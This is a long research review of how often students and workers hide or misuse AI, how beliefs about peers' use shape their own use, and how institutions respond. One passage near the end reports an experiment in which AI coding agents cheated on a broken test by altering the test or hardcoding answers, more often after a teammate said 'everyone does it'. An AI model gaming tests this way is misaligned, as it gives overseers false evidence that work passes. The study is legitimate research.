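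AI may have changed how high school students cheat without increasing how many do. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2024 study by Victor Lee and colleagues, who found that the share of high school students who reported cheating changed little after ChatGPT came out. If students who used to copy from friends or websites now copy from a chatbot, AI misuse could be common and growing while cheating overall stayed about the same. This is plausible because about two-thirds of students in the New Zealand survey, described in the section on cheating before chatbots, already admitted some misconduct.

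### Evidence that doesn't rely on confession

A university's count of proven cases would fall well short of the true number of AI misuse cases. Chirikov says that staff may spend a long time trying to prove AI use, while evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect. Newton reports that markers who suspect AI text often don't feel confident enough to start a misconduct investigation. The count would therefore rise if the university put more effort into investigating, even if students' behavior didn't change.

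Software that detects AI text in submitted work would catch more. Newton describes the detectors as largely accurate but easy to get around, and nobody can check their results independently. Students can run AI text through "humanizers", services that disguise it. Even a perfect detector would measure AI use rather than misuse, because it has no information about what the lecturer allowed.

Grades are less direct evidence of misuse. Chirikov analysed more than 500,000 course enrolments in 84 departments at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Students Are Learning Less and Getting Higher Grades Because of AI*, grades rose mostly in courses with more writing and coding, where take-home work carried the most weight. A grades in courses exposed to AI rose by 30% after ChatGPT's release. If that is a relative increase, a course that once gave A grades to 40 of every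 100 students would now give them to 52. Chirikov concludes that students are using AI to cheat on some of their work.

These figures are better evidence that AI has affected grades than that students have misused it. Students who used AI with their lecturers' permission would also get higher marks on take-home work, and some may have learned more from a good AI explanation. The figures also don't show how many students misuse AI, since a student may misuse it and still get the same grade.

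Chat logs show what people ask AI to do, so they don't depend on what people later admit. In a 2025 study of students' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Kunal Handa and colleagues found that 39.3% were about designing practice questions, editing essays or summarising material. Another 33.5% asked for technical explanations or for solutions to assignments. Contractor and Reyes found that students' accounts of how they use AI broadly agreed with these logs, and argue that social desirability bias can't fully explain what students report. This suggests that students describe their use fairly accurately, but a log rarely shows whether a student used a solution in an assignment or whether the course allowed it.

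### What would each explanation of the gap mean?

The gap between how much students say they misuse AI and how much they say their peers do could exist because students hide their own misuse, because they overestimate their peers' misuse, or because the questions about themselves and their peers don't match.

Underreporting is the best supported of these explanations, because the list experiments and the direct questions covered the same behaviour and produced different results. If underreporting explains most of the gap, students judge their peers fairly accurately, so there is little misperception to correct. If a college followed Dartmouth's advice to share what students report and told them that only 8% paste AI text, that figure could be less than half the true rate.

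Adjusting Michigan's 22% for underreporting, using the ratio of two and a half, gives about 54%. The typical student would then be someone who often breaks the rules, and the 80% who thought poorly of their peers' compliance would be right. The same adjustment raises essay drafting at Dartmouth from 17% to about 42%. That is still a minority, so the 63% who thought that their peers did this would still be mistaken if they meant most of them. The 42% is probably too high, because drafting an essay with AI is often allowed and students then have no reason to hide it.

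There are good reasons to expect that students overestimate their peers' misuse to some extent, which would leave a false belief to correct. Students can see a chatbot on a classmate's laptop, as the Chicago team noted, but not what it is for, and they don't notice a classmate who is writing her own essay. The Michigan researchers compare this to drinking, which students also overestimate among their peers, and consider overestimation as likely an explanation as underreporting. But none of these surveys measured peers' misuse independently, so they don't show how large the overestimate is.

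If the questions don't match, part of the gap isn't an error, as in the example of the six classmates. This matters most where researchers compare the percentage of students who do something with the percentage who hold an opinion about other students, as at Chicago and in the national Dartmouth figures. Mismatched questions can't explain everything, because the essay and concept questions at Dartmouth had the same form but produced gaps of 46 and 6 points.

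Comparing the gap between reported and perceived use across tasks doesn't settle the matter either, because underreporting and overestimation can both make it larger for essays than for explanations. Underreporting would do so because students are embarrassed to admit that AI wrote their essays, but not that it explained something to them. Overestimation would do so if a student who sees a chatbot on someone's screen suspects the worst, since she will then overestimate essay-writing much more than harmless questions.

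A survey could separate the explanations by asking students what percentage of their classmates had handed in AI text as their own in the past term, and using a list experiment to measure how many had done so. Newton used a list experiment but didn't ask about peers, while Contractor and Reyes asked for a percentage but not about misuse. In the earlier worked example, 20% of students misuse AI while people believe that 50% do. The 20% is close to what the list experiments found in 2023 and 2024, but no comparable measurement supports the 50%.

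## How much do workers hide their AI use, and what do they assume about colleagues?

About half of the workers who use AI admit to breaking a workplace rule with it or keeping quiet about it, while only about one in ten students admit to cheating with it. This gap doesn't show that workers are less honest, because the surveys of workers ask about a much wider range of conduct and many employers have no rule on AI to break.

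### What workers admit

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 32,000 workers from 47 countries, using representative online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne. KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, supported the study and published it with them.

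Of the workers who used AI, 57% had used it in what KPMG calls non-transparent ways, such as presenting AI content as their own or avoiding saying they had used it. Almost half had gone against their employer's policies, and 48% had put company information, such as sales figures, into a public AI tool. These figures include everyone who gave any answer but "never", so they count workers who rarely did these things the same as workers who do them every day.

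Most other surveys come from companies that sell workplace software. WalkMe, part of SAP, polled over 1,000 American workers for a survey that Fortune (2025) covered. It polled 2,037 a year later, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* describes a PagerDuty survey of office professionals, and BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey by Slingshot. Atlassian polled 1,006 American knowledge workers in spring 2026. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* covers more than 1,500 British workers.

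| Survey | What workers said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 47 countries who use AI, 2024–25 (KPMG) | Presented AI content as their own, avoided revealing AI use, or similar | 57% |
| WalkMe, US, 2025 (Fortune) | Hid AI use to avoid judgment | 48.8% |
| Slingshot (BetaNews) | Keep their AI use quiet | 45% |
| PagerDuty (TechRadar) | Shared AI-assisted work without saying so | 38% |
| British workers (HRreview) | Don't tell bosses or senior colleagues | One third |
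| WalkMe, US, 2026 (Lichtenberg) | Passed off AI work as their own | 32.5% |
| US knowledge workers, 2026 (Atlassian) | Not entirely open with managers and peers | Just over 20% |

Some workers don't mention their AI use but aren't trying to hide it. In the Slingshot survey, workers under 29 mostly kept quiet because they feared judgment or thought AI would look like cutting corners, while older workers saw no need to mention it. Some people now see a chatbot the way they see a spellchecker, as a tool they wouldn't expect a colleague to mention using.

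Changing attitudes can also change survey answers. The share of workers who told WalkMe that they had passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open about their AI use. Or they may have stopped thinking of a chatbot's draft as somebody else's work, in which case fewer would say they passed it off even if they did the same thing as before. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers becoming more comfortable with AI, which is consistent with both explanations.

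The surveys are also weak evidence about the workforce as a whole. Atlassian found that 94% of knowledge workers use AI at work, but when Gallup polled 23,717 American employees of all kinds in February 2026, only 28% used it at least a few times a week. Claims that half of workers hide their AI use are therefore usually about office staff or people who already use AI.

### Breaking a rule, or working without one

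The surveys mostly don't ask whether a rule forbade what workers did or whether anyone expected them to disclose it, so they don't measure misuse. In 2025, Gallup found that only 30% of American employees said their organisation had guidelines or policies on AI. In the Melbourne study, two in five workers reported a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether there was one. More than half (56%) had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, a group that includes both people who unknowingly broke a rule and people whose employer had none.

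The PagerDuty survey comes closer to measuring misuse. In it, 66% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work while thinking their employer didn't permit it, though some may have been wrong about the rules. The share was 72% in organisations with at least 1,500 employees and 60% in smaller ones.

In the Melbourne figures, 67% of workers whose employer banned generative AI reported going against policy, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% where workers were unsure of the policy, and 33% where there was no generative AI policy. Workers in the last group may have had other rules in mind, such as those on confidential data. KPMG takes the figures as a sign that bans may not work.

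The figures don't show that bans increase rule-breaking, because the percentages cover only people who use AI, and a ban changes who those people are. Suppose a firm of 100 people bans AI and 20 use it anyway. If 67% of those 20 admit to breaking policy, the firm has about 13 rule-breakers. In another firm of 100 with no AI policy, 60 people use AI and 33% of them admit to breaking some rule, which is about 20 people. The firm with the ban has a higher percentage but fewer rule-breakers.

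Workers may find it easier to break AI rules if they think their bosses do too, an excuse known as "condemning the condemners." In the PagerDuty survey, 81% believed that leaders operated under different standards. That belief has some basis. Gallup found in the second quarter of 2026 that 51% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 26% of employees who don't manage anyone. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 53.4% of top executives admitted concealing their AI use.

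### Hiding it from whom?

Interviews suggest that workers choose whom to hide their AI use from. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic's Claude had conducted, mostly with people from crowdwork sites. One software developer said that the developers shared AI tools with one another, but "we completely hide it from management and our product people." A task that took 16 minutes with AI had earned the developer a long weekend.

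Van Nuenen and colleagues used a language model to sort the accounts by what AI concealed. Workers let AI hide how much effort, attention or knowledge went into their work in 822 cases and avoided doing so in 50. They were more careful about whether a text sounded like them and whether they could stand behind it, where the split was 464 to 344. One nursery teacher, who had trained a chatbot on old observations of children, deleted the dashes that might reveal she had used AI and didn't tell colleagues, because "there's a bit of stigma around it".

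Some workers take pride in hiding their AI use. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers and found that they saw removing the signs of AI as proof of professional expertise. Shame therefore can't be the only reason people hide their AI use, and the most skilled users may be the hardest for colleagues to notice.

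According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. The most common approach was to tell clients only if they asked. Hwang and colleagues, cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), found that workers assume clients can already tell. This gives freelancers another reason to stay silent, since they may not think they are hiding anything.

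The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* presents survey results as a double standard. In a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models, 46% said they wouldn't reveal that AI had played a role in their work, and 54% said other people should. But these could be two separate groups, since the percentages add up to 100. The 46% who wouldn't disclose their own AI use could all think that nobody has to.

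### What do workers think others do?

People can underestimate how many others write with AI, whereas surveys of students report the opposite. For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) surveyed 647 Americans in November 2024 through Prolific, a paid survey website. In the previous two weeks, 45.7% had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone. On average, they guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever done so, and only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Their guesses for weekly use were also below the sample's rate of 37.9%, at 31.6% for the public and 24.8% for people close to them.

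But Zhu and Molnar compared the guesses with the participants' own behavior, and the participants weren't typical Americans. In the previous two weeks, 72% of them had used a chatbot for some purpose, whereas a nationally representative survey that Zhu and Molnar cite found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI at all in August 2024. If that is right, the share who used it for messages must have been lower still, and the guess of 42.4% may have been too high rather than too low.

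The lower guess for close contacts is harder to dismiss. The same people gave both guesses, and everyone is part of the public and close to somebody, so people's close contacts shouldn't use chatbots much less than the public does. But the friends of Prolific users might, if Prolific users are unusually keen on technology. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer to believe that those close to them write their own messages. If that also holds among colleagues, a worker could accept that "everyone" uses AI and still think her own team mostly doesn't, which would weaken the effect of any headline saying so.

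The contrast with students is partly due to how the question was asked. The Middlebury students also had to name a percentage, and on average they came about as close as the participants here, whose guess about the public was within 3.3 points of the sample's own figure.

Some surveys about colleagues have the same flaw as the student surveys that asked only whether peers do something. For *The AI Workplace*, Berman, Daly and colleagues (2025) surveyed 767 people, most of them knowledge workers, on behalf of a consultancy that helps companies spread AI use. They report that people overestimate others' use, because 28% of respondents thought people used AI daily and only 15% used it daily themselves. But 28% is the share of respondents who held that opinion, not their estimate of how many people use AI daily.

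Managers' beliefs show the same problem. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* reports that top executives thought 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. HRreview's *Leaders ‘overestimate’ how much workers use AI* reports the opposite from a survey for the training company Multiverse, in which 59% of leaders believed that employees worked with AI daily and 42% of employees said they did. McKinsey's result deserves more weight because it compares executives' estimate of the share of employees using AI with the share employees reported, whereas the Multiverse figures compare a share of leaders with a share of employees. McKinsey's result is also consistent with developers hiding their tools from management.

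None of these surveys asked workers what share of their colleagues break AI rules. The closest evidence comes from the Melbourne study, in which 47% of workers who use AI said they had used it in ways that others could consider inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. As with students, this gap doesn't prove that workers overestimate misuse, because many people can hear about one colleague who pastes client data into a chatbot.

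Workers are also more likely to notice AI use when the result is bad. In a survey cited by *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Careful use passes unnoticed, so someone who judges by what she notices could wrongly conclude that few colleagues use AI and that most of those who do are careless.

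### The price of admitting it

Workers have good reason to fear being judged for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people see those who use AI at work as less competent and less motivated. In Atlassian's experiment, 961 American knowledge workers judged the same email from an imaginary colleague, with a note that either disclosed AI use or didn't mention AI. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project when the note disclosed AI use. They also rated the colleague who disclosed it ten times lazier, though a ratio that large can arise when hardly anyone calls the colleague lazy without the disclosure.

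Saying that AI had helped support the team and client, rather than saved the worker time, raised the share who would recommend the colleague from 43% to 51%. That was still well below the share when nothing was said. The laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use. Atlassian didn't assign people to such teams, so the culture may have changed their views, or the teams may have attracted people who already liked AI.

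In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to act on such views. First, participants counted emojis in five crowded grids for a bonus of £1. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 people from a representative British sample each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy other people's bonuses, at 1p for every 5p destroyed. They gained nothing by doing so.

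Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to the model, and 36% if the person had used it for all five grids. The average participant gave up about 7p to punish someone for using a model that the experimenters had provided, so people penalize permitted AI use as well as misuse. Regular users of language models increased the punishment less as the other person's use rose.

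Some of the people who could use the model had to report their own use, and they might have lied.

| Grids solved with the model | Bonus destroyed, actual use visible | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Niszczota and Grützner stress that participants punished a claim of no use more than proven non-use, which suggests that they doubted the claim. The difference is only 1.8 points, though, and participants did not punish the claim significantly more than having no access to the model. They punished admitted full use about 21 points more than claimed non-use, so someone who had used the model for every grid would have been punished far less if they had lied.

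The emoji task may exaggerate the penalty because effort is its whole point, but a study with real employment at stake found a similar reluctance. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay.

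When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less even though they knew that evaluators had been told to judge them on expected accuracy alone. Assuring evaluators that the workers had good track records, and telling the workers about this assurance, made no difference.

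Their fear of being penalised for using AI was realistic. Almog later had some of the workers rate one another, with their pay depending on the accuracy of the person they ended up paired with. They marked people down slightly more for following the AI three additional times than for giving one wrong answer. Workers who expect others to penalise AI use may be basing that partly on how they would react themselves.

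### Fewer admissions, weaker denials

If admitting AI use has bad consequences, some people will deny it, which misleads colleagues in two opposite ways. Suppose that 40 people in an office of 100 used AI to write a report. If all 40 say so, everyone knows the true figure and can believe the 60 who say they didn't. If 30 of the 40 hide it, colleagues hear 10 admissions and 90 denials, and a third of the denials are false. Colleagues who believe everyone will think only 10 people used AI, while those who know that people hide it will doubt all 90 denials, including the 60 honest ones.

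Most people seem to assume that others write their own messages until something reminds them that AI might have done it. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, participants read an email from someone called Alex and rated his character. ChatGPT had written all the emails. On a scale where the average rating was about zero, Alex scored 0.39 when participants were told that he had written the email himself and −0.94 when they were told that AI had. With no information, he scored 0.43, so participants apparently didn't consider AI at all. When they were told that AI might have written it, his score fell to 0.13. If participants were weighing the two possibilities, that score implies they put the chance of AI at only about 19%.

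A headline like "Everybody uses AI at work" is the same kind of reminder. It contains no information about any particular colleague, but it could lower readers' opinion of everyone whose work they read, including colleagues who wrote every word themselves. Those colleagues would then get less credit for not using AI, and so have less reason to keep avoiding it.

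## Does believing that others use AI change a person's own use?

Believing that others use AI probably makes people use it more, at least when the use is allowed. In the best experiments so far, parents offered more money for an AI subscription for their teenager when they supposed that more of the other teenagers used AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether students cheat more after hearing that their classmates cheat with AI. The only evidence on that is surveys in which students who think misuse is common are also more likely to misuse AI, and students who say they use it because everyone else does.

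### Students who think others cheat

Stone (2025) surveyed 733 undergraduates, of whom 41% reported using AI in explicitly banned ways and 59% reported ambiguous uses. Students overestimated how much their peers cheated, and this overestimate predicted their own cheating. But the cheating may come before the belief, since students who cheat tend to assume that others do too.

Experience with AI and excitement about it also predicted cheating in Stone's survey. A student who is excited about AI probably has friends who are too, so she may both use it more and see more people using it, even if she and her friends don't influence each other.

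The 41% is far higher than the one in ten who admit to cheating when other researchers ask them directly. This may be because many students who use a chatbot when a lecturer has banned it don't call that cheating.

Other surveys link AI use to injunctive norms, meaning what people think others approve of. In *How to prompt ethical use?*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues surveyed 540 university students in Singapore about using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Injunctive norms were among the significant predictors, along with how much control students felt they had and what they expected to gain. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) reports that social influence correlated more strongly with trusting and enjoying chatbots than with intending to use them. A claim about classmates might therefore make a student more comfortable with a chatbot well before it changes how she uses it. These findings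 are also correlations, and the same doubts apply.

### What students say moves them

About 40% of Dartmouth undergraduates feel they have to use AI on assignments done outside class because so many of their peers do, according to Contractor and Reyes. That is almost the same share as in Dartmouth's national survey. At Middlebury, some students told Contractor and Reyes that blanket bans on AI are unfair because students who obey them fall behind classmates who secretly use it.

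One participant in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) thought that at least 80% of the class used AI, "so if I don't, then I am the dumb one". But participants mentioned time and workload more than anything else. About 34% mentioned unclear or missing rules, and the same share thought that nobody would detect their AI use.

For *Everyone’s using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it* (2026), Fu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 23 students at a large public American university in mid-2025. They found that friends and teammates set the rules students followed on AI, often in place of the official ones. One student said you have to assume that everybody uses AI even where the syllabus forbids it, so not using it puts you at a disadvantage. Another had professors who disapproved of AI, but felt encouraged by friends who got accurate answers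 from it.

Friends can also discourage AI use. A hockey player said that many teammates were very careful with AI or avoided it, because a player who got caught would hurt the whole team.

One student ran classmates' discussion posts through an AI detector, which flagged 80 to 90% of them. Someone who sees a result like this will probably conclude that nearly everybody cheats, even if the detector is wrong or the course allowed AI.

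Fu and colleagues interviewed only students who had some experience with AI. This excluded people who think that everyone uses AI but still refuse to use it themselves, who would be evidence against peer influence. *The New Calculator?* (2025), also based on interviews, reports more mixed results. Half of its 26 students said they talked openly about AI with other students, but they still made their own decisions about when to use it, and one called the choice "very much individual".

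Both kinds of testimony are weak evidence about causes. Students may not know what influences them, as the park visitors who asked for the theft sign apparently didn't. A student who wanted an excuse would also say "I have to, because everyone else does."

### What would parents pay to keep up?

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, avoided both problems by putting real money behind the answers. In spring 2025 they recruited 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18, mostly in the United States, with some in Canada and Britain. They asked how much parents would pay for three months of a premium AI plan for their child, a product that costs $60. (Alex Imas also worked on the Chicago survey. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*.)

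People who only name a price have little reason to think hard about it, so the researchers used a method that rewards honest answers. Each parent stated the most she would pay for the subscription. For one parent in 100, the researchers drew a random sum of money. If her figure was higher, she got the subscription, and otherwise she got the money.

Suppose the plan is worth $20 to her. If she says $30 and the draw is $25, she gets a plan worth $20 when she could have had $25. If she says $10 and the draw is $15, she gets $15 when she could have had the plan. She can avoid both mistakes only by saying $20.

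Half the people who tried to take part failed a question about how this worked, and the researchers excluded them. That makes the remaining answers more reliable, but the parents who gave them may have been more careful than most.

Each parent gave four prices, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that the price for the percentage closest to the real share would count. On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use. The average offer therefore rose by about $11 between 20% and 80%, an increase of more than 60%, so it must have started at roughly $18 or less.

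There are two reasons for caution. Every parent answered for all four shares of users, and seeing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% together may have led some to guess that the researchers expected prices to rise with the share. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that support for banning AI didn't change with the share of users in a later experiment, as it might have if parents were trying to please. But each parent in that experiment saw only one share, so they had no pattern from which to guess what the researchers expected. The second reason is that the real share was above 70% in every region the researchers observed except South Dakota, so for nearly all parents only the 80% answer could cost them anything, though they had no way of knowing that.

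The researchers also randomly gave some parents a warning. All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. The warned group also read about a field experiment in which high school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning without it. The warning lowered parents' estimate of AI's effect on such skills by about 16 percentage points relative to the other group, and on average the warned parents now expected harm.

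They offered almost as much for the subscription as before. The average price fell by 36 cents, which could easily be chance, and the data are hard to square with a fall of more than about $2.50. The warning didn't make parents respond any less to what other teenagers did, either. (In a second experiment, which left out the sentence about writing and language, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.)

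The warning did increase the share of parents who would prefer that no student could use AI tools, from 44% among those who did not receive it to 57% among those who did. This is what one would expect in a rat race. A parent who thinks AI will harm her child in the long run may wish that nobody had it, but still buy it if she expects the child to fall behind without it.

People can want a ban for other reasons, though. Of the 458 parents who preferred a ban but let their own teenager use AI, about 20% said they allowed it to keep the child from falling behind. That was the most common reason, but most parents gave others, such as allowing AI only outside schoolwork or having no control over the teenager's use.

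Students show a similar mixture. *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a press release from the student social app Fizz, reports that 55.7% of 5,282 college students surveyed would permanently ban AI, including one in five of those who use it several times a day. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey, 92% agreed that AI use harms writing. Some of these students may use AI to keep up with classmates, but others may have a habit they would like to lose, as many smokers do.

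### Social pressure or a recommendation?

Parents might offer more for AI when it is popular because they take popularity as a sign that it works, which economists call social learning. Better information about the product would change the minds of parents who are learning from others, but parents under pressure would go on buying it, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

Bursztyn and colleagues reasoned that if parents took others' use of AI as a sign that it was good, they should rate it more highly and be less keen to ban it. They ran two more experiments to test this.

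| When | Parents | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 (two experiments) | 1,992 | The warning, at random; all parents also answered for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% | Price offered, support for a ban |
| June 2025 | 200 | An imagined share of 20% or 80%, at random | Support for a ban |
| October 2025 | 674 | A reported share of 40% or 80%, at random | Support for a ban, rating of the AI product, importance of skills |

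In June, support for a ban differed by two points between parents who imagined 20% and parents who imagined 80%. In October, parents who heard 80% rated the AI product 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale than parents who heard 40%, and their support for a ban was three points lower. Chance could explain all these differences. Parents who heard 80% also didn't consider AI literacy more important. The researchers concluded that the main cause was social pressure rather than learning.

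I find the ratings more convincing than the answers about a ban. Parents who learn that AI raises grades may want it banned for that reason, as a sports fan may want a drug banned because it works, so stable support for a ban doesn't rule out learning. The margins of error are also wide, especially in June, when a difference of 10 points in either direction could have gone undetected. The students who talked to Fu and colleagues mentioned both causes. The one who felt encouraged by friends' accurate answers had learned something about the tool.

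None of the four experiments in the table shows that *hearing* that others use AI makes parents buy it. In October, the researchers randomly told parents what share of teenagers used AI, but didn't ask what parents would pay. In the spring, they asked what parents would pay, but the parents only imagined the shares.

The October experiment also measured how far a claim changes beliefs. The researchers could truthfully tell parents either 40% or 80%, because both figures came from real samples of earlier respondents in the parents' own state. Although the two figures differed by 40 points, parents told 80% later guessed a share only 15 points higher than parents told 40%. At $1.83 for each ten-point rise in belief, that would raise the average offer by about $2.75, compared with $7.30 if parents had fully believed the figures. People who read that "everyone is cheating" may also only partly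 believe it.

Estimating b from the prices requires a further assumption, here that the amounts parents would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $60. Each extra dollar that parents would pay then adds one buyer per 60 parents, whatever the product's price. If use by other teenagers rose by ten percentage points, parents would pay $1.83 more, which would add about three buyers per 100 parents, so b would be about 0.3. That is higher than the 0.07 to 0.1 that the tax letters may imply, and lower than the 0.6 to 0.75 from the military academies.

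But this b is for buying a product that anyone may buy, and none of these parents was deciding whether to break a rule. Fear of falling behind could also drive a student who is graded on a curve to misuse AI. However, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay may have to worry about being punished and hiding what they did, which a parent buying a subscription does not. Others' behaviour could have a smaller effect on misuse than on buying, because guilt and fear hold people back, or a larger one, because believing that "everyone does it" weakens that guilt and fear. We can't tell which from the parents' experiments.

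### Following colleagues at work

Research on AI advice at work also concerns permitted use. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine starting a job at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. Participants read that either their colleagues or their boss usually asked for advice from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. They then read which of the two they had consulted themselves, and that the client was unhappy with the report. They rated how much they would regret the choice, from 1 to 5.

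| What the newcomer did | Others usually ask AI | Others usually ask an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.25 | 3.19 |

(These averages combine the groups who watched colleagues and the groups who watched the boss.)

In both settings, people regretted using AI more than they regretted asking an analyst, but the gap shrank when others used AI too. It made no significant difference whether those others were colleagues or the boss.

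Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that people copy others partly to avoid this kind of regret. That is plausible, but the participants only reacted to a choice that the story had made for them, and always after it had turned out badly. A 2018 study by Alexander, Blinder and Zak is a closer test of behaviour. As Kornowicz and colleagues describe it, the study found that people were more likely to adopt an algorithm after learning that others used it than after learning how accurate it was.

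Students who believe everyone cheats may expect to regret cheating less if they are caught, because they would feel less foolish. That would give them less reason to avoid cheating, even if the chance of punishment stayed the same. Nobody has tested this with AI.

### The experiment that nobody has run

In a registered Australian trial, *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) planned to ask 200 students in Sydney to guess what percentage of their peers used AI and approved of it. They would then randomly give some of another 300 students accurate information about employers' attitudes to AI skills. Because this information is not about other students, the trial would not provide the missing test of whether beliefs about others' AI use change a person's own use. The outcomes include planned use, what students would pay for an AI course, and whether they find "shadow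 use" of AI in their studies morally acceptable. The trial's last update, in November 2025, contained no results.

The trial is small even for its own question. It measures the acceptability of shadow use partly through a list experiment with 150 students in each information group. If the answers vary as much as they did in Newton's survey, the information would have to change the share of students who find shadow use acceptable by about 40 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

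The closest randomised test of "everyone does it" as a reason to cheat used AI agents, not people. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools, into teams of three. Each agent had to write a short program that would pass five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest program could pass all five. An agent could cheat by changing the test or by writing the expected answer into its program.

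Each team had a fourth member that the researchers controlled. In some teams it posted that it had faked the answer to a broken test and that "everyone does it". In others it posted that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, and in the rest it posted nothing. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the dishonest message, 62.9% after silence and 55.7% after the honest message.

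These averages understate the effect on models that cheat only some of the time, because the messages made no difference to models that always or never cheated. In the team's earlier study, three of the seven models always or never cheated. If the same was true of those three here, the dishonest message raised cheating among the other four by about 6 points, compared with 3 across all seven. This fits Granovetter's point that other people's conduct affects only those with thresholds in the middle.

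Agents that cheated were also more likely to describe cheating as normal after the dishonest message (13.7%) than after silence (3.4%). None of this shows what students would do, since an agent has no degree at stake and no friends in the class. The message also came from a teammate describing its own act, which is closer to seeing a friend cheat than to reading a statistic. Still, unlike the studies of people, this experiment assigned the message at random, had a silent group for comparison and recorded directly who cheated.

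A university could run a human version using real figures from the national Dartmouth survey, in which half of students say their peers paste AI text with little editing and 8% say they do it themselves. Researchers could randomly show some students the 50% figure, others the 8% figure, and the rest neither. The last group would be the control that the wood experiment lacked, equivalent to a path without a sign. All students would guess, before and after, what percentage of their classmates misuse AI, with a prize for accuracy.

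Students would then write a short essay for pay, under a clear rule against AI, in software that records pasted text and typing patterns. They would have to consent to the recording without learning exactly what it was for, because few would cheat if they knew. The software would miss at least some of the students who retyped a chatbot's answer from their phones. Afterwards, the researchers would have to explain that neither figure is a measured rate of misuse.

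The experiment would need many students. The two figures are 42 points apart, so if students react as the parents did, their beliefs would differ by about 15 points. If b is 0.2, as in the earlier worked example, misuse would differ by 3 points, say 23% against 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,900 students in each group. If they used a list experiment as imprecise as Newton's instead of recording what students did, they would need about 54,000 in each. Asking students directly would be cheaper, but a student who has just read that half her classmates misuse AI may find it easier to admit that she does too, and researchers couldn't tell that apart from a rise in misuse.

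A flat fee for the essay would remove the competition that seems to have influenced the parents, so half the students should compete for a bonus that goes only to the best essays. If the high figure increased misuse only among them, the likely cause would be fear of losing out. If students' guesses rose by 15 points but misuse stayed the same in both halves, the claim that everyone cheats would have changed students' beliefs without making them cheat more, at least on a single essay.

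## What do institutions do when they conclude that misuse is universal?

Universities, schools, employers and courts have had to write rules on AI without knowing whether a belief in widespread misuse causes more of it. Those that think everyone uses AI have mostly allowed it, moved the work to where they can supervise it, or asked people to disclose what AI did. They rarely cite a measured rate of misuse as a reason.

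### Allowing AI where nobody can check

The University of Sydney went further than most institutions. In November 2024 it announced that from the first semester of 2025 students could use AI in assessments by default, except in exams and tests or where a teacher ruled it out (University of Sydney, 2024). In the second semester it began sorting all assessments into two lanes. Staff supervise "secure" assessments in person and can allow, limit or ban AI in them. Nobody supervises "open" assessments, and teachers may not ban or restrict AI in them, according to the university's slides.

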